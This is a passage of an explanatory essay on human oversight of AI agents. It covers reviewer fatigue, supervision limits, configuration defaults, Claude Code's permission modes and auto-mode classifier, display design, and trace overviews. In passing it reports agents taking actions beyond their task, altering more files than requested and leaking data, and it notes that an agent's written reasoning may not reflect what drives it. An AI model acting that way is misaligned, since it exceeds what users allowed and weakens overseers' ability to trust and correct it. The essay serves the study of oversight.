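A developer may be able to manage three agents for 20 minutes but not for a whole day. The best-known evidence on fatigue is a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies, reported in Harvard Business Review in *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* by Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Boston Consulting Group. The article defines "AI brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's capacity, and 14% of the AI users said they had experienced it, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). Workers who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk.

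Hallsworth's essay *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* discusses a survey in which people whose use of AI demanded a lot of oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue. Those who could confidently hand repetitive tasks to AI felt better. Workers rated their own productivity higher with up to three AI tools and much lower with four or more, according to Fortune (2026).

This limit of three tools isn't directly comparable to the three sessions that were most common in the ParallelPilot interviews, because using a tool is not the same as supervising an agent. Someone might use a chatbot, a transcription program, a translator and an image generator in one day without supervising any of them for more than a moment. The workers also rated themselves only once. People who use four or more tools may have more demanding jobs to begin with, and the survey can't separate the effect of the job from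 the effect of the tools.

Software developers report more mixed effects. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers' use of coding agents, found that agents increased mental load for 31% of technical users and reduced it for 51%. Mental load was barely correlated with how many hours people thought they had saved (0.11). One respondent described doing more work but with a much more tired brain. Averages can therefore hide a large minority who find work harder with AI, and a manager who looks only at output won't notice them.

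### Can limits keep oversight from saturating?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents weakens a person's ability to supervise them. They start from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation". The more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when it fails. They expect AI agents to have the same effect, because people who delegate their thinking have fewer occasions to look for evidence, question results or learn the subject. They also warn of a feedback loop. Developers train AI models partly on human responses, so careless oversight could reinforce behaviour that careful overseers would have stopped.

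Under the proposed remedies, makers of agents should add deliberate pauses at important points and help overseers regain their grasp of what is happening. Employers should rotate people, train them to recognise their own fatigue, and maintain their skills in the work itself. The argument draws heavily on older automation and on studies of people using chatbots. It shows why a decline is plausible, but doesn't measure how fast someone who supervises several agents loses the ability to catch faults.

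Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, treat the problem as one that organisations can plan for. One failure they examine is when more arrives for review than the reviewers can act on. They want an organisation to match its controls to how much authority it has over the agents. A company that runs every agent in a system can change any of them, but it loses that power when its agents deal with agents that belong to others.

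The two obvious ways to control saturation are to limit volume and to pass the hardest or most serious cases to someone else. Hallsworth suggests recommended limits on how many AI systems one person supervises at a time, and fan-out research offers a way to set them. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. A 70% limit gives a reviewer 42 minutes of each hour for requests, enough for 21 two-minute requests or 8 five-minute ones. When requests exceed that limit, the company has to run fewer agents, add reviewers or automate routine decisions.

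Escalation reduces the first reviewer's workload, but somebody still has to handle the requests. If ten reviewers each escalate two cases an hour to the same specialist, and each case takes 10 minutes, the specialist receives 200 minutes of work every hour.

The two positions differ largely on whether a reviewer's capacity stays the same. If it does, a company can measure it once and set a limit. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, a limit that suits a reviewer in the first month will be too high a year later, and the company won't notice unless it keeps testing. A very low limit is also risky. Hallsworth describes exhaustion from checking too much and inattention from having too little to do, and thinks the same person can suffer both on the same day.

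Limits and escalation also apply only to cases that reach the queue. To catch faults that raise no request, someone has to check a sample of unflagged finished work, which takes time from the same hour. A reviewer who reserves 15 of the 42 minutes for these checks can answer 13 short requests instead of 21.

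## Why are settings left wrong, and can good defaults help?

A setting, such as a limit on how many agents one reviewer handles, stays in force after the person who chose it has stopped thinking about it. An operator who misreads a display can correct the mistake at the next look, and one who presses the wrong control often sees the system respond at once. But a wrong setting may have no visible effect for months, until the situation it governs comes up. By then the person who chose it may have forgotten it or left.

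Hadoop, a program that spreads the storage and processing of data over many computers, by default kept its data in a folder meant for temporary files. A new user could install Hadoop, load data and work without trouble until the computers restarted, which wiped the folder. *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2015) describes a user who left this default unchanged and reported two major data losses on a dozen machines.

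### Ten switches, 1,024 states

With *n* on-off settings, a system can be in 2<sup>*n*</sup> states. Ten settings give 1,024 states and twenty give more than a million. Testing each state for one minute would take 17 hours with ten settings and about two years with twenty.

Most settings don't affect each other, so nobody has to check every combination, but it is hard to know which ones do. Ten settings form 45 pairs, and the 412 settings of one storage product that Xu and colleagues studied form nearly 85,000. In the data-processing program Spark, one setting turned on a service that accepts jobs over the network, and another required a secret key from whoever submits a job. Each is sensible alone, but the service did not support the key, so an administrator who turned on both could have believed the service was protected. *An Evolutionary Study of Configuration Design and Implementation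 in Cloud Systems* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2021) reports that the developers later made the program reject the combination.

Claude Code's starting permission mode also depends on how settings interact. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's settings file cannot start a terminal session in auto mode. If the file specifies auto mode, the program ignores that setting and uses the built-in default, even if the developer's personal settings name another mode. If the handbook is right, a developer who has chosen Manual mode can open such a project and end up in auto mode, which is usually the built-in default. The VS Code version never reads the project's files for the starting mode, so the same project can start in a different mode there.

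### Settings that nobody changes

Developers often add a setting because they don't know the right value. When Hadoop's developers were unsure about one number, somebody asked, "how about making it configurable?" Xu and colleagues searched the mailing lists and the web and asked 15 Hadoop users, but found nobody who had used the setting. MapReduce, the processing part of Hadoop, grew from 17 settings in 2006 to 173 in 2013.

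To find out which settings people use, the researchers obtained the configuration of every customer running one version of a commercial storage system they call Storage-A. They also collected configuration files that users of the Apache web server and the MySQL database posted online. They counted a setting as changed if its value differed from the default.

| | Storage-A | Apache | MySQL |
|---|---|---|---|
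| Installations | Many thousands | 168 | 260 |
| Settings examined | 412 | 90 | 221 |
| Changed by nobody | 23.3% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Changed by fewer than 1% of users | 54.1% | 31.1% | 49.8% |
| Changed by more than half of users | 6.1% | 16.7% | 10.0% |

Only 25 of the 412 settings in the storage system, Storage-A, had been changed by more than half of the customers. The Apache and MySQL figures are weaker evidence, for two reasons that don't apply to the Storage-A data. People often post their files when something has gone wrong, and 1% of 168 installations is fewer than two.

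Xu and colleagues then hid or removed settings that almost nobody changes, replaced settings that accepted any number with a short list of choices where five values covered what people used, and cut long lists of options. For Storage-A, this eliminated 51.9% of the settings (about 214) and simplified 19.7% of the rest, while affecting fewer than 1% of customers. That is still a fair number out of many thousands, and those customers may have had unusual needs, so the researchers suggest keeping advanced settings available on request.

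Settings that users never change can still cause malfunctions, because a default doesn't suit every system. The researchers examined 620 configuration problems that users had reported. In 332 of them, a wrong value had caused a malfunction and the report showed the user's settings. In 137 of those (41%), the user had kept a default that didn't suit their system. The share ranged from 17.5% for Apache to 53.3% for MySQL.

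But this result doesn't show that removing unused settings prevents errors. Of the 94 wrongly kept defaults in Storage-A, only three concerned settings that fewer than 5% of customers changed. Most of the errors were in settings that many other customers had changed, and the proposed rules would have kept those settings. Removal might help indirectly, because the important settings would be easier to find among 198 than 412. Xu and colleagues believe it would, but acknowledge that they can't show a link between the number of settings and the number of errors from their data.

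Finding the right setting is hard. In 17% to 49% of the reported problems, users didn't know what to change or how, and in more than four in five of these cases they couldn't find the setting. A MySQL user who wants to "speed up insert performance" needs max_heap_table_size, one of more than 80 settings that control a size. Searching the manual for pages that contained all of a user's words found the right page in only 15 to 26% of cases. Searching for any of the words usually found it, but among dozens of irrelevant pages. A search tool that also favoured commonly changed settings put the right one in its top five results in more than 60% of cases.

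Xu, Pandey and Klemmer (2016), in *An HCI View of Configuration Problems*, attribute much of the problem to the plain text file in which administrators enter values. The file gives little guidance, and the explanation is in a separate manual that may run to thousands of pages. They found that only a third of the questions in a sample from a forum for system administrators concerned errors. Most of the others came from people looking for a way to do something, but about a fifth of all the questions were about which software to choose, which a better settings file would not answer.

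### Defaults that nobody tested

Six years later, Zhang and colleagues found that developers were still adding settings about eight times as often as they removed them. The researchers examined 1,178 changes, made between 2017 and 2019, to the way four widely used cloud systems handle configuration. By then, wrong settings caused 16% of production incidents at Facebook, where engineers changed configuration thousands of times a day.

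The study also supports having settings. Developers had turned 169 fixed values into settings, 92 of them after the fixed value had caused a failure, slow performance, wrong results or excessive use of resources. For example, a waiting time that suits a small disk may be too short for a very large one. Removing a setting is safe only if one value suits everybody.

The developers rarely chose defaults by careful testing. They changed 81 defaults over the period, 50 of them in response to problems that users had reported. For 32 numeric defaults, the researchers looked for how the developers had chosen the new number. They found systematic testing in nine cases and no record in 13. In the other ten, the developers had adjusted the old number until a reported failure went away. Even after measuring the effects of one default under different loads, the developers of the HBase database changed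 it three more times.

A program can also check a value before using it, so that a mistake shows up at startup instead of months later. Developers made 50 of 67 changes to checking code only after users had reported a failure. More than half of the new checks for particular settings were very simple, such as making sure that a value wasn't empty or was within a permitted range.

### What people allow their agents to do

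Unlike a strict database setting, a strict setting for an AI agent interrupts the user all day, so developers do change it. In Claude Code, an allow-rule lets the agent run a certain kind of shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) without a prompt. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one such rule by hand, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

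Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python to run anything. An interpreter runs any script it is given, so a developer who allows every Python command to stop prompts about tests has also allowed a script that deletes the project. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had allowed almost anything. In the second, about half of them had, or roughly a quarter of all active users.

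Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had used the loosest permission mode, which skips the checks, or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the loosest mode. A small number of heavy users could account for many of these sessions, and some of them may have been working on isolated machines, where the mode is appropriate.

These permissions tend to get looser over time. A developer notices within minutes when a permission is too strict and loosens it, but has no reason to tighten one that is too loose until the agent tries something harmful. At the nuclear plant with over 1,100 displays, raising an alarm setpoint required a supervisor's approval, while a developer can allow all shell commands alone in seconds.

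Developers also write rules in ordinary language. Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md, in which a developer might write that the agent must never publish the software without asking. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites research which found that such instruction files are the most widely used of eight ways to configure coding agents. The agent usually tries to follow the rule, but the written rule cannot stop it from publishing.

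Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files to see how many of their security rules Claude Code could enforce with a built-in control. The share was 4.4% when the control had to cover the whole rule, and 14 to 17% under looser standards. For example, a permission rule can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that exact command. No built-in control can enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", because none reads the contents of what the agent saves. Both rules look the same in the file, and the developer gets no sign of which one can be enforced.

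The figures cover only the rules that Yan's method found, about two-thirds of the total, and some teams enforce rules with their own tools. They also count controls that the developer may not have turned on, so fewer rules may have had an active control in practice. Yan suggests that the program mark each rule as enforced or advisory, which would give the developer feedback while they are still thinking about the rule.

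### Why people keep a default

If people rarely revisit their settings, the default matters a great deal. Psychologists give several reasons why people keep it. Changing it takes effort. People may also take it as advice, assuming that whoever chose it knew what suits most users. And they may see it as something they already have, so changing it feels like giving something up.

Some defaults have large effects. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes an experiment on organ donation in which 82% of participants chose to donate when donating was the default, 42% when not donating was the default, and 79% when there was no default and they had to choose. The default of not donating therefore kept many people from a choice they would have made if asked.

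*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Where the choice was yes or no, making an option the default raised the share of people who took it by 27 percentage points on average. Across all the studies the effect was 0.68 standard deviations, which is large for an intervention of this kind. But the results varied widely. Ten showed no significant effect, and in two the default made people significantly less likely to take the option.

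Two trained raters judged how strongly each study's design brought into play each possible reason for sticking with the default. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like a recommendation or like the existing state of affairs. Effort made no measurable difference, but few of the studies varied how hard it was to opt out, so effort may still matter. In Chile, people who didn't want to be organ donors at one time had to submit a notarised statement, which is a much bigger obstacle than a checkbox.

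The average may be too high, because journals prefer studies that find an effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for signs of this and concluded that, if anything, large effects were missing from the literature. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed a larger collection of "nudges", ways of steering people's choices without forbidding anything. For the group that includes defaults, correcting for the bias reduced the average effect from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43. Keeping only the most precise result from each study gave an estimate of 0.23, with weak evidence that the effect is real. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) also reports an average near zero after correction, from a later review of 14 meta-analyses.

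These corrections are a good reason to distrust 27 points as a forecast. But they average over very different interventions, so they don't show that defaults do nothing. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects to using any single number for hundreds of studies with different methods, outcomes and populations. A designer who wants to know what a particular default will do has to measure it.

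The effects of a default also have to be measured for long enough. When companies in the United States automatically enrol new staff in a retirement plan, many more of them join. Earlier research credited this with raising savings by 2.2% of income, according to InvestmentNews' *401(k) auto features don't help savings as much as thought, researchers find*. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) tracked the effects for longer in nine plans and estimated 0.6%. People often withdrew the money when they changed jobs. Some plans also raised contributions each year unless the employee objected, but only 40% of employees with this default took the first increase on schedule.

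Claude Code's permission prompts show the same limit. Manual approval was the default in June 2026, but a quarter of sessions started with the checks off. People are most likely to keep a default when it causes them no noticeable inconvenience, as with the unchanged settings in Storage-A. If it interrupts them every few minutes, many will change it.

### The change of August 2026

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. The change took effect a week later but did not apply to everyone.

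| User | New sessions from 14 August |
|---|---|
| On a Pro, Max or Team plan, with no default of their own | Start in auto mode, after a notice in the program |
| On one of these plans, with a different default already set | Keep that default, but may get a one-time question about switching |
| On a Team plan whose administrator had set a default | No change |
| On an Enterprise plan, or reaching Claude through the API or another company's cloud | No change unless they or their administrator turn auto mode on |

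Anthropic said it was leaving the last group out for now to give administrators time to review the change, and that it planned to include the group within about a month. It also stopped charging users on the individual and Team plans for the extra computing the classifier needs. On 22 October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps the following week, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers would get the change later, after an email to their administrators.

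Some companies had already switched to auto mode by choice. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, reports that Garner Health turned it on for all 550 employees. The company's platform engineering manager then adjusted his own settings so that the classifier would not approve messages to other people. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers block the most dangerous commands in their settings. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto switches out of auto mode when he works on live systems and checks each action himself. Anthropic chose these examples to promote the feature, so they show what skilled users can do with the settings, not what most people do.

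### Who should decide?

The best argument for the new default, auto mode, is that it reaches people who never open the settings. Suppose 1,000 users each meet one dangerous command. 900 of them review prompts like the paid testers in Anthropic's study, who refused 13.6% of such commands, and the other 100 are careful and refuse 95%. In Manual mode, they stop about 217 commands in total. If everyone moves to auto mode, where the classifier caught 89% in the same study, about 890 are stopped. If the 100 careful users then switch back to Manual, the total rises to 896. On these assumptions, changing the default stops about 673 more commands, while letting careful users switch back stops only about 6 more.

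The default helps less with the people who had taken the most risk. A developer who had already made the loosest mode their default gets at most a one-time question, and one who turns off the checks with a command each time they start the program isn't covered. However, auto mode does set aside broad allow-rules and sends the commands they would have allowed to the classifier.

The sum also leaves out the risk that one error in a shared default can affect everyone who uses it. A thousand people reviewing prompts make different mistakes, but a classifier that misjudges one kind of command misjudges it for every user, just as Hadoop's default folder was wrong for every user whose machines restarted. Anthropic can correct such a fault for everyone at once, but only after learning of it.

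Critics can still object that the vendor now makes a decision that used to belong to the user. Anthropic writes and revises the classifier's general rules, and an action the classifier allows appears only as another line in the trace. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizeable gaps in transparency and user control. Anthropic also has commercial reasons to want fewer interruptions. It says auto mode makes it more practical to leave models built for long tasks running for hours, and that the business users who adopted it deliver about 25% more code changes.

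A vendor's interest can coincide with the user's, and Anthropic published its reasons and made switching back easy. But a default also works as advice, and this advice is incomplete, because Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The Gusto engineer knows this and switches modes. People who have never opened the settings are the ones the default is meant to protect, but they are the least likely to know when to switch. Enterprise administrators got months of notice and the promise of an email, while individual users, who have no security staff to ask, got a week and a message in the program.

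A vendor could make every new user pick a mode instead of choosing one for them. This worked well for organ donation, where most people had a view when asked. It may work less well for permissions. In Yan's experiment with a simulated day, 35 people each set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could tell the assistant to go ahead, ask first or never do it, and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant did ask, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40% among people who had set no rules and judged every action. Overall they blocked only about 40% of such actions. Yan recruited some of the rule-setters later, without random assignment, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the groups. But 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through did so because a participant approved them.

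## Is it better to remove information or to reorganise it?

A good default spares people a decision, but it doesn't reduce what they have to watch. Taking information off the screen would, but Woods and colleagues argued in 1998 that designers should usually keep the data and arrange them differently. Their report was for the US Air Force, whose intelligence analysts had more messages than they could read.

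### Three diagnoses of data overload

People who complain of data overload may mean that the screen is cluttered, that there is too much work for the time available, or that they can't tell which data matter. Woods and colleagues find that each complaint leads designers to a different remedy.

The remedy for clutter is to show less. In the early 1980s, designers asked how much data a person could take in at once and wrote guidelines that limited how full a screen could be. Under one guideline, the ideal screen had 18% of its pixels lit.

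When the problem is too much work, the remedy is to automate some of it, for example with software that sorts messages or alerts the analyst to important ones. Claude Code's auto mode is a recent example. Woods and colleagues think such software is necessary but not enough, because the operator has to supervise it too, and the software still has to work out what matters. In the mid-1980s, engineers built programs to diagnose faults from live sensor data, but the programs investigated every change in every reading and quickly bogged down. They needed an extra step to pick out the unexpected changes, which required a model of what the system should be doing.

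If people can't tell which data matter, the remedy is to organise the data around how the system works. Woods and colleagues consider picking out the relevant data the root difficulty, but point out that people do it well in ordinary surroundings. The psychologist Max Wertheimer remarked that when he looked out of a window he saw a house, trees and sky, not 327 shades of brightness. People see the shades as a few objects, so the number of shades doesn't overwhelm them. For the same reason, the number of lit pixels is a poor measure of clutter, and adding marks to a screen can make it easier to read if the marks show what belongs together.

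A practised observer can manage with very crude organisation. In 1977, the astronomer Jerry Ehman was reading a printout from a radio telescope in Ohio. It had a column for each of 50 radio channels and a new row every 12 seconds, with digits and letters showing the strength of the signal. Most entries were blank or low. In one column he found the sequence 6EQUJ5, a signal that rose to 30 times the background and fell again, and he wrote "Wow!" in the margin. The signal stood out because the printout still included the quiet channels.

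### The case against removal

When a designer takes data off one screen, the operator has to look for them on another. Suppose a designer splits a page of 40 readings into two tidier pages of 20. Of the 780 possible pairs of readings, 400 now have one reading on each page. To compare the two readings in such a pair, the operator has to switch pages and remember a number, which is the work that made people slower in Seidler and Wickens's experiment. The interface as a whole is therefore harder to use, even though each page is simpler.

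Removing only the unimportant readings would not reliably avoid this, because a reading's importance depends on what else is happening. A message that a valve is closed may only report the valve's position. If the valve should be open, the message indicates a mistake. If the valve feeds a tank that is running low, the message may explain why, but it hardly matters if another pipe is already filling the tank. Any fixed ranking of readings will be wrong in some of these cases. Woods and colleagues mention a nuclear accident scenario that is difficult because the reading needed to solve it is usually unimportant.

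Their best-known example comes from the first Moon landing, in July 1969. As the Apollo 11 lunar module descended, its computer displayed a program alarm with the code 1202. The astronauts didn't know what it meant, and some of the controllers on the ground had to ask too.

Peter Adler, who helped program the computer, explains the code in *Apollo 11 Program Alarms* (1998). Each job the computer ran needed one of seven small blocks of memory. Wrongly set radar switches made the computer keep starting jobs to process radar data that weren't there, until no block was free. It then restarted, resumed essential jobs such as steering the engine, and dropped the radar jobs. His colleague Don Eyles estimates in *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer* (2004) that the radar problem took about 13% of the computer's time and caused five alarms and restarts.

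The right response to such a code depended on the other readings. Under rules worked out shortly before the mission, controllers could ignore certain alarms, even if they came up several times, as long as the other readings were normal. If they were bad, the astronauts might have to abandon the landing. Removing the code as harmless would have been right that day, but could have been wrong if the module had also been drifting off course. Ranking it as an emergency could have ended a good landing.

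The episode also slightly weakens Woods and colleagues' argument, because the context came from people who had prepared for it, not from the display. According to Monash Lens' *Koos control* (2019), a simulation 15 days before the landing had prompted two controllers, Steve Bales and Jack Garman, to go through every possible computer error and decide which ones required an abort. Garman had put the answers on a handwritten cheat-sheet. Sorting alarms in advance can therefore work well if the rules refer to the circumstances as well as the code.

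### Where removal works

Removal can work well for items that almost nobody uses, as Xu and colleagues found with the settings of a storage product. Clutter also causes problems, as when pilots turn off a moving map that looks too crowded and lose everything on it.

If designers remove a setting, the program keeps working with a fixed value, and a customer who needs another value will probably notice and complain. But if they remove a reading, the operator has nothing in its place and may not know that it would have helped.

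Records of past use are also weaker evidence for readings. Suppose a designer removes 500 readings, each of which operators need in only one disturbance out of 1,000. If these needs arise independently, the chance that a given disturbance calls for at least one of the missing readings is

$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 39\%$$

In practice, operators would need the missing readings during the same few disturbances, so the true figure would be lower. Still, a designer who is almost certain that each reading can be safely removed can fairly often be wrong about at least one of them. Hiding a reading instead of deleting it, as alarm suppression does, reduces the damage only if a busy operator thinks to call it up.

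Designers can instead leave everything in view and emphasise the part that probably matters. Woods and colleagues prefer this, because people can still notice the rest and change their minds. But emphasis can also mislead. Conejo (1998), in *The Effects of Highlighting, Validity, and Feature Type on Air-to-Ground Target Acquisition*, had people match targets on a map with a pilot's forward view. The map sometimes highlighted a target, and 60% of the highlights were correct. Correct highlights gave no significant benefit, and wrong ones made people perform worse. Conejo advised against highlighting targets unless the highlighting was sure to be accurate.

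### Overviews and ecological displays

An overview display shows the state of the whole system at once, usually in less detail than the pages beneath it. The refinery at Milford Haven had no overview display before its explosion. Some overviews keep the detail. Woods and colleagues describe a display for planning medical evacuations that shows each patient as one mark. A planner can follow a single patient, or look at the marks together to see where the schedule is getting blocked.

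Ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen proposed around 1990, is a systematic way to decide what such a display should contain. Designers start with the system's purpose and the physical limits and relations that govern it, such as the rule that water entering a tank must either stay there or leave, whereas they usually start with the events they expect and the information each one requires. They then draw these relations so that people can see them without doing calculations. The relations still hold during unforeseen events, so the display should help then too.

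Take a tank that holds 1,000 litres. Water flows in at 60 litres a minute and out at 50, and the level alarm comes on at 600 litres. On a conventional screen the operator sees three separate numbers, all within their normal ranges. But the numbers are related:

$$\text{expected volume} = 1{,}000 + (60 - 50) \times \text{minutes}$$

After ten minutes the tank should hold 1,100 litres. Suppose it holds 950. Then 150 litres are missing, or 15 litres a minute, and the tank probably has a leak. The level is falling by only 5 litres a minute, so the alarm will not come on for another 70 minutes.

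An ecological display could draw the inflow and outflow as two horizontal bars, one above the other, with a line joining their ends. The slope of the line shows whether the level should be rising or falling. Beside the bars, a drawing of the tank shows the actual level and a mark for the expected one. If the tank leaks, the two separate within minutes, even if nobody anticipated a leak at that spot. A faulty flow meter would produce the same gap, so the operator can tell from the figure only that the readings are inconsistent, not what is wrong. At Milford Haven, where a closed valve appeared open, a figure like this might have exposed the contradiction if it used measured outflow rather than the valve's reported position.

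### A test in a nuclear simulator

Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, tested the idea with six licensed crews in a full simulator of their own type of plant, a boiling water reactor. The new displays covered only the turbine side, so the results concern the six turbine operators. The researchers compared three kinds of display:

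- computer versions of the plant's original wall panels
- an improved version of these, with some better graphics and small trend graphs
- ecological displays

Each crew worked through six scenarios, two with each kind of display. The plant's procedures covered the faults in three scenarios but not in the other three, where the operators had to reason out what was wrong. The researchers scored detection (the first five to ten minutes) separately from the 30 to 40 minutes of dealing with the fault. An expert watched and awarded up to three points for each action on a list specialists had drawn up beforehand.

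After adjusting for workload, the researchers found no overall difference between the displays (p = 0.41). Operators did better with the ecological displays in only one of the four combinations, when detecting faults that no procedure covered. This interaction was significant (F(2, 9) = 6.08, p = 0.02) and accounted for 12% of the variation in scores. The displays made little difference when faults were familiar, or to how well operators dealt with any fault after finding it.

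The gain came where the theory most strongly predicts it, which makes it more believable. But each crew completed only one scenario of this kind with each display, giving six trials per display. The theory also predicted a benefit in the later phase, which did not appear. Lau and colleagues suggest that operators were by then mostly carrying out a plan, using controls that were the same on every display. The scorer could presumably see which display was in use, which may have favoured the new design. However, the operators had about seven hours of training for the experiment and years of experience with the ordinary panels, which favoured the old design.

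A plant already has alarms and procedures for the faults its engineers expect. If ecological displays help only with unexpected faults, they are useful alongside those alarms and procedures but cannot replace them.

### Interfaces for checking an AI system's work

People who oversee AI systems often have to check many finished outputs instead of watching a live process. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave 12 people with grading experience, in groups of three, test answers that an AI model had already marked. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking every answer again and comparing their marks with the model's, but they soon found this impossible and frustrating.

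The groups then designed their own interfaces on paper. All four kept every answer available but added ways to sort, filter or group the answers. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer and included only a button for finishing the whole task, because people tend to judge every item when each has an accept button. One participant wanted to see the model's general marking policy instead of its individual marks, which would let a person find a repeated error once instead of 41 times.

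People who check only some of the answers will miss any errors in the rest. For example, someone who checks only the students who failed will never find one who passed by mistake. Some participants looked at answers with full or no marks, where they expected the model to do badly, some looked at students who had narrowly failed, and others picked whatever was easiest or most fun. The researchers didn't test whether any of the paper designs would help people catch more errors.

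A later study put similar ideas into a working system. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI learning assistant helped the course's 159 students with exercises, in 2,493 interactions. Besides their ordinary teaching, the tutors read anonymised conversations and commented on at least five a week, describing how the assistant should have behaved.

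After six weeks, the tutors described the work as repetitive. They couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect, and they felt cut off from the students. In the ninth week, the researchers made six changes:

- a filter for choosing conversations, for example by length
- a way to save a conversation for later
- an inbox with responses to the tutors' comments
- a page for sharing conversations with other tutors
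- a way to send a message to a student
- a single revision of the assistant's instructions, based on the tutors' comments so far

The tutors liked the filter and the sharing page best. Seven of the eight valued being able to choose what to read, and one said that sharing created "a sense of community". Ratings of mastery, or how well tutors felt they understood and handled the task, rose for seven tutors and stayed the same for the eighth. Although tutors praised the sharing page, all but one rated the task as no more connected to other people than before, or less so. They used the new interface for only about three weeks. All six changes were introduced together, so the ratings can't show which one helped.

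The tutors still doubted that their comments mattered. The researchers had used the comments to change the assistant only once, so no screen could have shown much effect. Faas and colleagues conclude that when an overseer's work isn't linked to the system's behaviour, the problem is one of oversight, and interface design can't fix it.

The interface also gave the tutors no standard for a good answer. Nobody had settled how much help the assistant should give, and one tutor noticed having judged the same behaviour as a fault in one chat and a strength in another. An interface can show tutors where they disagree and give them a place to discuss it, but someone responsible for the course has to set the standard. Until then, nobody can count the errors that the tutors miss, and the study didn't try to. It measured whether the work was bearable and satisfying, which affects whether people keep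 doing it carefully, but not whether their oversight was effective. Tutors used the filter partly to find the most interesting conversations, which aren't necessarily the ones with faults.

### Can anyone draw an overview of an AI agent?

An ecological display depends on a good model of the system. Woods and colleagues rank supervised systems by how good that model can be. Reactors and aircraft follow well-understood physical laws. The human body is harder to predict, partly because it regulates itself and varies from person to person. Organisations are harder still, because analysts have only rules of thumb about how people behave, and people who know they are being watched may try to deceive the watcher.

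An AI agent is an engineered product, but supervising one is more like supervising an organisation. Nobody can write an equation for what the agent should do next, as one can for the tank. Mitchell and colleagues warn that its written reasoning may also be a poor guide to what drives its actions.

Several research groups have built overviews anyway, mostly by organising the trace around goals and steps. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws a long research run as a tree that shows the goal, the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, its reasons, and the papers and other products it collected. VibeTrace, the tool in *From Watching to Steering* (2026), draws a coding agent's run as branches and marks errors in red. In one example, a user saw three errors in one branch, worked out that the agent had done its research but failed to build the web page, and concluded that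 it needed permission to write files.

There is some evidence that such overviews help people understand a run. *AgentGUI* (2026) reports a test in which eight people answered 14 or 15 questions about each of two runs, such as what the agent had produced and how it had spent its time. They got 93% right with the new interface and 80% with a standard dashboard (p = 0.031), a difference of about two questions per run. Five researchers tried *TraceView* (2026), which shows an agent's software repair attempts as a graph. They reviewed it favourably but wanted the graph to be easier to read and navigate. Overviews of long runs can themselves become too large to take in.

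Answering questions about what an agent did is easier than noticing that it did the wrong thing. VibeTrace's red marks help when a step visibly fails, but an agent that has misunderstood its task can complete every step without an error. A tree built around the agent's own goals would then look orderly. ParallelPilot's dashboard also did little to help developers judge the work. An overview may even make people overconfident. One interface in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions with links to the evidence for each, raised people's confidence, most of all when they were wrong.

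A more promising approach may be to model the agent's surroundings instead of its thinking. Files, permissions and network connections follow fixed rules, whatever the agent intends. In the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues, a display that traced the contents of each outgoing file back to their source would have shown the full invoices leaving, much as the tank display shows the missing water. With a similar display, a developer who asked for a change to three files could see at once that the agent had altered nine. Hossain and colleagues' experiment gives the idea some support, because the more detailed prompts succeeded.

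Such a display would catch only faults that break a known relation. It could show that the agent had touched the wrong files, but not that it had written a poor summary or solved the wrong problem in the right files. Woods and colleagues also warn that a display built on a model may use the wrong model, and that experts tend to go back to the raw data when the data are uncertain and a mistake would be serious. An overview of an agent therefore has to include links that take a reader who doubts it to the right lines of the full trace.

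## Does it help to show detail in stages?

An overview with links to the full trace is an example of staged disclosure, which means showing a few main items first and the rest on request. Designers also call it progressive disclosure. Settings pages with an "Advanced" button and menus with submenus work this way. All the detail remains available, but people ask for it only if the first view gives them a reason to.

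### Training wheels

The idea goes back at least to the early 1980s, when John Carroll and Caroline Carrithers watched beginners learn a commercial word processor. The beginners often picked a function they didn't need, landed in a state they didn't understand, and struggled to get back. People learning on the complete program spent almost a quarter of their time recovering from such errors.

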